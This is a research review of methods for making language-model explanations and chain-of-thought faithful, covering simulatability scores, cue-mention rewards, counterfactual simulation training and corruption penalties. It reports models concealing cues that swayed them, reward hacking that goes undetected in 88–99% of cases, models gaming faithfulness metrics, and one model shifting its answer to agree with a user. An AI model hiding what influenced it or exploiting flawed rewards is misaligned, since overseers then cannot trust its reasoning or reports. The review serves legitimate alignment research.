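A harder test than naming the key word in a tweet is to add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, such as a stray adverb or a teacher's opinion, and see whether the answer changes. The explanation should cite the addition as a reason if and only if the answer changes. The mismatch penalty then compares two yes-or-no facts, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation cites the addition. This comparison needs no attribution method, so it avoids the problem that LIME and integrated gradients disagree.

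### Origins: helping an observer predict the answer

This approach grew out of attempts to grade explanations by how much they help someone predict a model's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) automated the grading in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They used a second model, called a simulator, that reads an explanation and predicts the first model's output.

The trouble is that "the answer is B" helps a simulator more than any real explanation could. Hase and colleagues couldn't simply discard explanations that give away the answer, because most sensible ones do. By their simulator's estimate, about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset gave it away, and about 97% in another. They controlled for it instead. The simulator predicts each output from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone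 is enough, it "leaks" the answer. The score is

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

where each $G$ is the average gain in the simulator's accuracy, within that group, from adding the explanation to the question.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. In that group, the simulator is right 72 times from the question alone and 76 times with the explanation, a gain of 5 percentage points. In the other 20 cases, it is right 10 times without the explanation and 8 times with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 84% because of the leaking explanations, but the LAS score is −2.5 because the others mislead the simulator.

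On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 99.97% of the model's outputs. Their LAS score, which includes the adjustment, was only 4.34 points, with a margin of 4.12. By contrast, the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

Hase and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations that help the simulator without leaking. For a question $x$, output $\hat y$ and explanation $\hat e$, they added this term to the loss:

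$$-\alpha \log p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) + (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

Here $p$ is the simulator's probability for the output, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. The first part rewards explanations that help the simulator predict the output when it also sees the question, and the second penalises explanations that let it predict the output without the question. In one setting the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, but only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant. That change raised the score from −15.83 to −10.08, so by this measure the explanations still made the simulator's predictions worse. A version that used reinforcement learning was unstable.

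### Asking about a different question

Leaking is such a problem because the simulator predicts the same output that the explanation is about. If the simulator has to predict the answer to a different question, knowing the first answer helps much less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this principle to evaluate 18 leading models, measuring how much their explanations improve an observer's predictions on related inputs.

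*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train a model on related questions. The aim was to reduce contradictions, such as a model saying that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and then saying that penguins can't. The researchers had GPT-4 write follow-up questions to an explanation and Claude 2 answer them in line with it, then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the results. Consistency, the share of follow-up answers that match what a simulator expects from the explanation, rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, the relative gain was 4.5%.

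Chen and colleagues give "all birds can fly so penguins can fly" as an example of a consistent answer. It would be better to drop the false generalisation about birds, but their method keeps the explanation and fits new answers to it. Similarly, one of the trained model's explanations of why one Marvel film came after another stayed practically the same, yet consistency on the follow-up questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the answers had changed. Accuracy improved slightly overall, so the training did no obvious damage. But Chen and colleagues were aiming at consistency, which they distinguish from faithfulness, and the consistency score can rise entirely because the model changes its answers to fit its explanations.

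### Rewarding agreement between influence and mention

Cheah and colleagues keep the answers out of the reward and train only the explanation. Their method has four steps.

1. The model answers a question.
2. They insert a word or a user's opinion into the question, and the model answers the new version separately. If the answer changes, the insertion was influential.
3. They show the model the altered question with its second answer and ask it to continue with an explanation. If the insertion appears in the text, it counts as mentioned.
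4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if the insertion was both influential and mentioned, or neither. Otherwise it earns 0. GRPO then trains the model on 16 sampled explanations per prompt.

The inserted words are grammatical but arbitrary. A program finds a suitable slot, such as before a verb, and a language model picks the most natural of several candidates. The opinions are sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", and they always support a wrong answer. Each influence label comes from a single comparison of two answers, which is noisier than the four reruns that Zhou and colleagues used. The labels are also based on the model before training, so they can go out of date.

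For evaluation they use phi-CCT, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* introduced in a study of 75 models. It is the correlation, across many questions, between whether something changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Phi-CCT is derived from the correlational counterfactual test, which measured influence using token probabilities, but it requires only a record of whether the answer changed.

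Consider 100 insertions, half of which changed the answer:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Did not change the answer | 8 | 42 |

The explanation earns a reward in 40 + 42 cases, so the mean reward is 0.82. The correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 42 - 10 \times 8}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 48 \times 52}} \approx 0.64$$

A model that mentions every insertion gets the 50 influential cases right and the 50 harmless ones wrong, for a mean reward of 0.5. A model that never mentions an insertion also gets 0.5, for the opposite reason. More generally, if a model mentions a share $a$ of the influential insertions and a share $b$ of the harmless ones, its mean reward on balanced data is

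$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Only the gap between $a$ and $b$ counts, so a model gains nothing by mentioning more of everything. In the example, $a$ is 0.80 and $b$ is 0.16, which gives 0.82 again. If a model always or never mentions the insertion, $\phi$ is undefined (zero divided by zero) because the model's mentions don't vary.

All this depends on having equal numbers of cases where the insertion did and didn't change the answer, which Cheah and colleagues achieved by discarding surplus cases. If only 10 of 100 insertions changed the answer, a model could earn an average reward of 0.9 by never mentioning them. Wrong suggestions rarely change leading models' answers, so training on a natural mix of cases would mostly teach them not to mention influences.

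### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues tested two skills, detection and disclosure, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained detection with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model saw the question with and without the insertion and learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion changed its decision. They trained disclosure with the reward described above.

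The paper's text gives the same user-opinion results for supervised training and reinforcement learning, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, but the appendix lists these figures under reinforcement learning. According to the appendix, supervised training raised Qwen's correlation between predicted and actual influence from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions and from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words. Llama's detection figures are probably wrong, because its results on training and test questions are identical to three decimal places and each model scores better on the kind of insertion it was not trained on.

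The supervised models learned to detect an influence but not to disclose it. When they had to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word hadn't affected it. Cheah and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is needed for disclosure. That seems too strong, because the supervised models had only practised one-word verdicts and had never seen an explanation that names an influence. Zhou and colleagues got good disclosure from supervised training by including disclosures in the target text. The experiment by Cheah and colleagues does show that a model can learn to answer questions about its own decisions without changing how it explains them.

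Reinforcement learning with the mention reward worked well on the kind of insertion used in training. The table gives phi-CCT on test questions, with margins of about 0.03 to 0.04.

| Model | Tested on | Before training | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
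| Qwen3-8B | Opinions | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Training on one kind of insertion transfers little to the other. The one exception is Llama's 0.18, which the text and the appendix again report differently. Cheah and colleagues describe it as transfer from random words to opinions, and argue that a model that had merely memorised a habit of mentioning adverbs would have no reason to mention a teacher. In the appendix, the transfer runs from opinions to random words, and training on random words left Llama's score on opinions almost unchanged. A similar argument could be made for this direction, since a habit of mentioning teachers shouldn't help with adverbs, but one small effect in one of two models is weak evidence.

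Results on new datasets also varied, and the headline figure of 0.691 is the best of four. It is Qwen's score for opinions, which rose from 0.05 and was higher than on familiar questions. Llama's opinion score rose from 0.01 to 0.25. For random words, neither model reached 0.10.

### What counts as a mention

The reward checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one test question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and "tutorially" was inserted into the option "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion". Llama had chosen that option before the insertion, but switched to making sure that the directions were accurate. After training on random words, it explained that Remy would want to be concise, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or "tutorially" organised. This explanation contradicts Llama's new answer and doesn't mention any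 effect of the inserted word, but it earns the full reward because it contains the word.

Other insertions change the correct answer. In one question, a white bike is tied to a street sign, and the model must decide whether it follows that the bike is tied to a sign. It does, but it doesn't follow that the bike is "robustly" tied. Both models switched from yes to no when "robustly" was inserted, and both cited the word in their explanations even before training. Any careful reader would have done the same, so mentioning the word here is little evidence of self-knowledge.

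Opinions allow an easier shortcut because they always support a wrong answer, and the model's own answer is already in its context when it writes the explanation. It could use the rule that Zhou and colleagues scored, and mention the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. On balanced data, the accuracy they found for that rule would give a correlation of at least 0.52 to 0.78. The trained models' scores on test questions, 0.61 and 0.66, are in that range, which doesn't prove that they use the rule. But the possibility makes the lower scores on random words more interesting, since the answer alone doesn't reveal whether an adverb mattered. Cheah and colleagues ruled out one cruder trick, because the trained explanations that correctly named an influence copied no more of the prompt than before training. The explanations also got shorter, which may be another sign of gaming.

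One way to check for such shortcuts is to show an outsider the question and answer without the explanation, then ask whether the insertion mattered. If the outsider guesses as well as a reader of the explanation, the explanation has added nothing.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) includes a control of this kind. Hase and Potts also use a simulator, but they ask it about a counterfactual, and they train the chain of thought that comes before the answer instead of a post-hoc explanation. Their method has five steps.

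1. **Make pairs of questions.** In the main version, they add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion or a code comment that marks one option as correct. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for example by turning "most" into "least". They keep only those generic questions on which the simulator and the model initially disagree.
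2. **Run the model on both questions**, once per question for cues. For generic counterfactuals they sample 16 chains of thought for the original question.
3. **Run the simulator twice.** It reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual. Then it predicts again without the chain of thought. A chain counts as faithful if the first prediction is right.
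4. **Build training examples.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. The rewriting prompt asks directly for a statement that the cue influenced the answer. The rewritten chain becomes a positive example and the original a negative one.
5. **Train the model, and repeat from step 2** for up to six rounds.

For a question $x$, with $r^+$ and $y^+$ the reasoning and answer of the positive example and $r^-$ and $y^-$ those of the negative one, the loss is

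$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term makes the faithful chain more likely, and the second makes the unfaithful one less likely. The second term has a weight $\lambda$ of 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. $R$ is 5 if the chain of thought determined whether the prediction was right, and lower otherwise.

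The loss covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so training can change the model's answers. The simulator seldom predicts from the answer alone that a cue had an effect, so the examples with a weight of 5 are mostly ones where the model followed the cue. Training on them teaches the model to follow cues as well as to report following them. Hase and Potts chose that weight because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models. They also mix in many of the model's own responses to the questions without cues to keep its other answers stable. Neither measure guarantees that every answer stays the same.

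### Results with cues

On SNLI with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of influenced answers that the simulator could identify from the chain of thought rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The simulator's predictions without the chain of thought hardly changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

The answer-only simulator is a rather weak control because it seldom attributes the answer to the cue. A rule that does so whenever the answer matches the cue would be harder to beat. But that rule gives a false alarm each time the model reaches the cued answer for other reasons, and Hase and Potts made this common by having a fifth of the cues point to the correct answer. A false-alarm rate below 3% is therefore fairly good evidence that the chains of thought give the simulator information that the question and answer do not.

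Most of the other results are scored by the geometric mean of two shares: the share of influenced answers that the model correctly says the cue influenced, and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly says the cue did not. A model that always says the cue influenced its answer scores zero, as does one that never says so. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by about 35 points after training. Asking for honesty did much less. The best prompt, which told Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked, added 11 points, while training added 36.

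Training also helped with new material. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU, improved from 0.55 to 0.90 on school science questions and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exams. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, both started at about 35% on unseen cues. The smaller one reached 61% and the larger one 70%.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she doesn't think so. The model says it was wrong if the prompt leaves out her opinion. When her opinion is included, the untrained model notes it but reasons that eating the donut was minor, and never says that her opinion influenced the answer. The trained model argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate and says it would normally tell her so, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the answer she wanted.

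A reader of the second response can tell what the model would have said without the opinion, which is useful whatever the model's internal process was. It is less clear what training changed. The untrained model may already have been deferring to the opinion, and training may only have taught it to say so. Or training may have taught it a new procedure, in which it first works out an answer without the opinion and then switches. Since the chain of thought comes before the answer, the new text could be how the trained model actually reaches its answer. The explanation would then be accurate because the reasoning had changed to fit it. A simulator's correct predictions can't show which of these happened.

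### Where the simulator learned little

On generic counterfactuals, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from the chain of thought. On SNLI, the chain of thought added 1.5 points of accuracy before training and 2.4 afterwards. On questions about justice, its contribution rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On two other datasets, about everyday morality and law, the answer-only simulator improved, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. Without this control, these gains would have looked like better explanations. There was no gain on MMLU.

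Hase and Potts suggest, plausibly, that these effects are small because a generic counterfactual can change almost anything about a question, and a short chain of thought can't cover every possibility. A similar problem arose in another experiment, where they put the cue in the counterfactual instead of the original question. The model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen, so it could only guess which cue to discuss. Its reasoning could mention a code comment when the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion, which didn't help the simulator. The task is much easier with ordinary cues, because the cue is already in the model's prompt.

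Some cues count against an option, such as a comment reading "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". They changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an option did, 18% of the time against 22%. Training raised the score for favourable cues from 34% to 72%, but the score for dissuading cues rose only from 53% to 57%. The model had trained on the same four dissuading cues and fitted its training examples perfectly, but it failed to apply what it had learned to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is negation, which language models have struggled with before. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the idea that the model had acquired a general ability to notice and report what sways it.

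Training on cues didn't help with generic counterfactuals, or vice versa. Together with the weak transfer between adverbs and opinions, this suggests that models learn to report only the kinds of influence they were trained on. Good results on unseen cues are consistent with this, since a new cue in favour of an answer closely resembles the training cues.

### Rewriting against reinforcement learning

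Rewriting supplies good examples even when a model almost never names its cues on its own. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning from eight sampled chains of thought per question, using the same reward. On unseen cues, rewriting scored 81%, compared with about 67% for pure reinforcement learning. Rewriting reached 78% on the main test in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Their choice of simulator favored reinforcement learning, since they had picked the one that gave it the best results.

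Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting shortened it slightly, to 133. Longer chains probably mention more things and so earn more rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards length along with disclosure, whereas rewriting can add the missing sentence directly.

The advantage depends on someone knowing what to put in that sentence. With cues, nearly every rewrite succeeded because the researchers could tell the rewriter what they had inserted. With generic counterfactuals, only 70% to 80% succeeded even after ten attempts, so Hase and Potts combine rewriting with many samples for those. For influences that nobody has identified, a developer would have to rely on sampling.

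### Disclosure under a reward for cheating

Developers may want disclosure most when later training encourages bad behaviour. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its scoring. They used a method called verbalization fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They took questions where a cue had changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer but the chain of thought didn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the answer it pointed to. They fine-tuned Llama on this edited reasoning, along with examples in which the cue had no effect.

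After that came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward, which paid for the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Seven cues appeared at this stage, and fine-tuning had used only two of them. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on an unmodified model and on one trained to ignore cues. Their main measure is the rate of undetected cheating:

$$\text{undetected} = (1 - \text{share of influenced answers that name the cue}) \times \text{share of answers influenced}$$

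The table gives averages for the five cues that fine-tuning had not used.

| Preparation | Names the cue, before RL | Names the cue, after RL | Undetected, before RL | Undetected, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning that rewarded following the cues, all three models followed them more than 99% of the time. The model trained to ignore cues almost never admitted to following them, although that training had looked like the best method before reinforcement learning. Verbalization fine-tuning kept working because a model can follow a cue and say so without losing reward.

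The jump from 43% to 94% is surprising because the flawed reward depended only on the final answer. Turpin and colleagues think that once a model has learned to discuss cues in its reasoning, doing so is an easy way to reach the cued answer, so reinforcement learning strengthens the habit. But the 94% is weak evidence that the model can tell when a cue matters, because by then nearly every cue determined the answer, and a model that named every cue would have had no undetected cheating.

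Earlier in training, the model was better at telling whether a cue had changed its answer. Just after fine-tuning, it correctly avoided naming the cue in 97% of the cases where the cue had no effect, and its balanced accuracy was 68%. Balanced accuracy rose to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began naming cues almost every time. So training did produce some real ability to discriminate, but further training removed most of it. Turpin and colleagues expect that a more realistic mix of tasks would avoid the decline. Balanced data, as in the experiments of Cheah and colleagues, would at least remove the incentive to name cues indiscriminately.

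The disclosures also became less useful. Before reinforcement learning, most of them stated both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Afterwards, a typical one was "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which warns the reader but doesn't reveal the alternative. Turpin and colleagues still counted these. The test that Hase and Potts use has an advantage here, because such disclosures would have been less help to a simulator that had to predict the answer without the cue.

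Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. Their own method improved the combined score by 27 points, and verbalization fine-tuning improved it by 5. They seem to have tested fine-tuning alone, whereas most of the increase Turpin and colleagues found came during the reinforcement learning that followed. The comparison may therefore understate how well verbalization fine-tuning works in the setting it was designed for.

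Both methods teach a model to write about exploiting cues, which Turpin and colleagues say carries a risk. Their cues were so simple that a model could exploit them without written reasoning, so the fine-tuning revealed no exploits that the model wouldn't have found during reinforcement learning anyway. On harder tasks, a model may have to reason in writing to find an exploit, and training it to discuss exploits could lead it to some that it would otherwise have missed.

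## Can a penalty make the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model that names its cues may still reach its answer without using anything it wrote. A simple way to test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought is to corrupt the chain and let the model finish. Suppose a model writes that 20 − 8 = 12 and someone changes the minus to a plus. If the model still answers 12, it may never have needed that step. Training can turn this test into a penalty by corrupting the reasoning and raising the loss if the answer stays the same.

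Models often ignore corrupted steps in their written reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting 1,733 steps of one category changed final-answer accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Corrupting a nearby step instead lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps build tightly on one another, where corrupting the same category of steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

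### Training on contradictory reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured dependence by swapping reasoning between questions. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to a version about Neptune, and write reasoning for the altered version. They then gave the model being tested the original question with this reasoning. When that model was GPT-4, it changed its answer only 30% of the time. On maths problems, it tended to treat the supplied steps as wrong and write correct ones. The test counts this as a failure to depend on the reasoning, although a careful reader would also correct the steps.

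Their remedy, FRODO, uses two small models, one that writes the reasoning and one that reads it and answers. For each question $x$, the reader trains on correct reasoning $r_w$ with the correct answer $y_w$, and on misleading reasoning $r_l$ with the wrong answer $y_l$ that it leads to:

$$L = -\lambda_1 \log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) - \lambda_2 \log P(y_l \mid x, r_l) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rank}}$$

Since the same question has two target answers, the reader can't get both right from the question alone. The ranking term $L_{\text{rank}}$ is low when the correct answer scores higher after correct reasoning than after misleading reasoning. (The paper prints this term with its sign reversed, but the description makes the intention clear.)

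On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, misleading reasoning lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reader by 39.9 points after FRODO training and by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. On a second dataset, the two drops differed by only 2 points. FRODO also answered more questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning can make an answer depend on the text but hardly on the argument because, as Paul and colleagues noticed, the reasoning in multiple-choice data often states the answer and the reader learns to copy it.

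### Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization

FRODO needs a wrong answer to train towards. Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) propose in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, requires only that the answer change.

1. The model writes reasoning $T$ and an answer $Y$ to a question $X$.
2. A small separate network, the editor, makes one to three changes to the reasoning, such as swapping a plus for a minus. The result is $T'$.
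3. A verifier, which for maths is a rule-based program, checks that $T$ was valid and that $T'$ is not. If either check fails, the trainer skips the penalty for that example.
4. The model reads the question with the corrupted reasoning, and the trainer records the probability it gives to each answer.
5. The trainer updates the model to lower this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid X, T) \parallel p(Y \mid X, T')\big)$$

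The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. The second lowers the loss when corrupting the reasoning changes the model's answer probabilities. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 28 a probability of 0.1 after the original reasoning. If the corruption changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero. If the two probabilities swap, the divergence is 1.76, and with λ at 0.5, the value Akter and colleagues used, the loss falls by 0.88. Although 28 is the result of the corrupted sum, the loss would fall at least as much if the model switched to any other answer except 12. KL divergence also has no upper limit, so with a large λ the second term can outweigh the first, and accuracy fell when λ was above 1.

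The penalty scores only the answer, conditional on the written reasoning. It trains the model to use that reasoning when it answers, but does not directly push the model to write different reasoning.

The table compares CSR with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2-13B. Sensitivity is the share of correctly answered questions where corrupting the reasoning changes the answer.

| Questions | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, CSR | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CSR |
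|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 22.4% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 25.1% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 19.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 28.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Natural Questions (retrieved passages) | 18.3% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

Rewarding the model for each correct step instead gave a sensitivity of 52.3% on GSM8K. The efficient version of CSR had a training overhead of only 8.7%. Its gains shrink on questions where a program can't easily tell valid steps from invalid ones, which are also the questions where people most need an explanation.

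Sensitivity would also rise if training had just made the model erratic. To check for this, Akter and colleagues paraphrased the input without changing its meaning. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that stayed the same after a paraphrase rose from 78.2% to 94.3%, so the model had become less sensitive to harmless changes while reacting more to damaging ones.

Training rewards the model for changing its answer after the reasoning is corrupted, and the sensitivity score counts how often the answer changes, so the rise from 22.4% to 85.1% mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Tests with kinds of edit that were not used in training are more informative. A model trained on swapped arithmetic signs changed its answer in 71.4% of cases when the edit swapped a comparison sign, and in 64.2% when it swapped words such as "all" and "some". On HotpotQA, after training on swapped names, the figures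 were 76.8% for words such as "before" and "after" and 73.5% for causal connectives. Ordinary fine-tuning gave between 8.7% and 18.2% on these four tests.

The training carried over less well to new questions than to new edits. After training on GSM8K, sensitivity on two other sets of maths problems rose only from 34.2% to 51.7% and from 28.1% to 49.3%. The model still seems to have learned something broader than a reaction to particular symbols.

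The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. One table gives the HotpotQA sensitivities as 25.1% and 84.6%, and another gives 28.1% and 80.5% for what appears to be the same comparison. One passage says that values of λ below 0.5 bring only minor gains, while another says that performance is robust from 0.3 upwards. These discrepancies are small compared with the reported effect, but they are a reason to replicate the result.

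### What does a changed answer show?

Akter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem about Jessie, who has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The model calculates that she spent 8 dollars and has 20 − 8 = 12 left. The editor changes the minus to a plus. The ordinary model still answers 12, and the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model "completely ignores the final reasoning step".

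The corrupted text, however, reads "20 + 8 = 12 dollars". The ordinary model could have copied the 12 from the text, which would mean its answer did depend on the final step. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies this as a general problem in corruption studies, where apparent sensitivity to reasoning may only reflect where the explicit answer sits in the text. The ordinary model might also have corrected the error, as GPT-4 did in experiments by Paul and colleagues. The CSR model followed the plus sign and overrode the stated 12. The example would have been much easier to interpret if "= 12" had been changed to "= 28" or deleted.

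*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) raises a broader objection to such edits. Swapping operators or numbers may disrupt how a model uses written reasoning, as well as giving it wrong content, so a changed answer is hard to interpret. The study avoids this problem by comparing runs with and without written reasoning.

CSR's verifier also leaves a loophole, because every corrupted chain that counts in training is invalid and every original is valid. A model could learn to check whether the equations hold and give some other answer when they don't, which would raise its sensitivity score as much as following the reasoning would. The answer 28 suggests that the model recalculated, at least in that case. A sharper test would change the reasoning but keep the arithmetic correct. For example, if Jessie started with 30 dollars and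 ended with 22, a model that follows the reasoning should answer 22.

The editor does little to close this loophole. Akter and colleagues reward it for short, invalidating edits and for the KL divergence those edits produce, which the model is also trained to increase. The editor therefore learns to make edits that already affect the model. In maths problems, 72% of its edits fell in the last 30% of the steps. Removing the KL reward lowered sensitivity by 12.2 points on average. Akter and colleagues take the learned editor's high score as a sign that the model resists gaming, but an editor trained to find corruptions that still had no effect on the model would have tested this better.

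A perfect sensitivity score would not show whether the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the professor's opinion swayed answers through reasoning that never mentioned it, and a model influenced in this way would pass the test.

The method may also work well only on short chains. Akter and colleagues report weaker effects when there are more than eight steps, since changing one operator may not disrupt a long argument. Paul and colleagues saw a similar decline in Llama-3-70B without this kind of training. Swapping its reasoning lowered accuracy by 66.9 points on two-step maths problems but did not lower it on seven-step ones. Current reasoning models write chains far longer than seven steps.

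### Removing whole steps

Deleting a sentence avoids creating text that contradicts itself. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) call a step necessary if deleting it changes the answer. On GSM8K, 87.5% of the steps written by o4-mini were necessary, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was needed raised the share of necessary steps on a sentiment task only slightly, from 14.1% to 15.4%.

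A low share doesn't prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because later steps can repeat information from earlier ones. If the sentence in which Jessie spends 4 × 2 = 8 dollars is deleted, the 8 still appears in the next sentence, in "20 − 8 = 12". Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes to its answer should have a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on the sentiment task would imply an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000. But the inequality makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting any one step leaves at least one route intact.

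Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR) turns the test into a reward. During reinforcement learning, the trainer drops a random reasoning step, rewards the model if its answer changes, and penalises it if the answer stays the same. A variant, LC-CoSR, adds a lower limit on the KL divergence between the answers with and without the step. Neither method needs an editor or a verifier. The drawback is that any change in the answer earns the reward, so a model could earn it by answering erratically whenever a sentence is missing.

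Basu and Chakraborty compared CoSR and LC-CoSR with CSR and plain GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 maths questions. In their version of CSR, they corrupted the reasoning by removing whole steps instead of changing operators. CSR and GRPO both ended with an average reward of −0.343, while CoSR reached −0.141 and LC-CoSR −0.129. They conclude that CSR's penalty doesn't help when the reasoning is corrupted by removing a step.

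That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. According to the paper, the average reward measures task performance, and nobody measured the necessity of the steps after training. A penalty that made the answer depend more on the written steps without lowering accuracy, which is what Akter and colleagues report, would also have tied with GRPO on average reward. If the reward instead includes necessity, as some of the discussion implies, CoSR had an advantage because it was trained on the quantity being compared.

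The only figure that bears on dependence is discouraging for the new method. During LC-CoSR training, the KL divergence between answers with and without a step was 0.0000035, so deleting a step had practically no effect on the answer. Basu and Chakraborty set the lower limit at −0.05, which could not prevent this because KL divergence is never negative. They describe the results as preliminary, and the experiment is too small and too unclear to count against CSR. But it leaves open whether CSR works for any corruption other than the local edits that Akter and colleagues used.

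### Reasoning that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a method that cuts the reasoning short instead of corrupting it and checks whether other models finish it the same way.

1. The model in training, the speaker, writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The trainer keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning and hides the rest.
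3. Three other models, the listeners, continue from each of these partial chains and give their own answers.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not it is correct. GRPO trains the speaker on this reward.
5. Separately, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA trains the speaker to give correct answers. The loss covers only the answer's tokens.

The hope is that reasoning that leads others to an answer is more likely to be what led the speaker there, but the connection is rather loose. Listeners who read that electricity needs an unobstructed path might well answer "open" too, although a metadata tag prompted the argument. Listeners also see the question, so they may agree with the speaker without relying on its reasoning. Hase and Potts subtract what a simulator can predict without the chain of thought, but REMUL's reward has no such control.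 The reward could even encourage a speaker to state its answer in the first few lines.

Sivakumaran and colleagues used two tests outside the reward to see whether the speaker had come to rely on its own reasoning. The first makes the speaker answer after only part of its chain of thought, and gives a higher score the more of the chain the speaker needs. The second inserts mistakes into the chain and gives a higher score the more they affect the answer. The researchers also counted how often the speaker named a cue that had changed its answer. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems.

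| Training | Accuracy | Names the cue | Early-answer score | Inserted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Matching reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
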